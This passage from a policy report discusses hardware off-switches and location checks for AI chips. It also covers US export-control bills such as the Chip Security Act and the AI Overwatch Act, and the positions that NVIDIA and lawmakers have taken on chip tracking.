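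Off-switches raise the sharpest political problem, because a government that remembers how the United States cut off two models in 90 minutes won't want a similar switch in its national data centre. The taxonomy mentions a design in which most or all of a group of governments must approve certain operations. If buyers were among those governments, no supplier could shut a data centre down alone, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Suppliers would probably do better to start with location checks and inspections, which buyers can accept without giving anyone control over their computers.

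### Chip-tracking bills in Congress

American law may soon require the simplest of these features. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way to detect whether an advanced chip had gone to a prohibited destination. Under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and could choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for the same reason.

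The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this, but it announced on 30 November that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

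On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the bill to the annual defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that the package would also include the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. None of the three bills had become law as of 4 December.

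The Chip Security Act would help a future safety regime by building much of the tracking system that Belfield proposes as a first step. The AI Overwatch Act would make such a regime harder to offer, because it would bar sales of chips as good as NVIDIA's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, no matter how carefully those countries regulated their AI developers.
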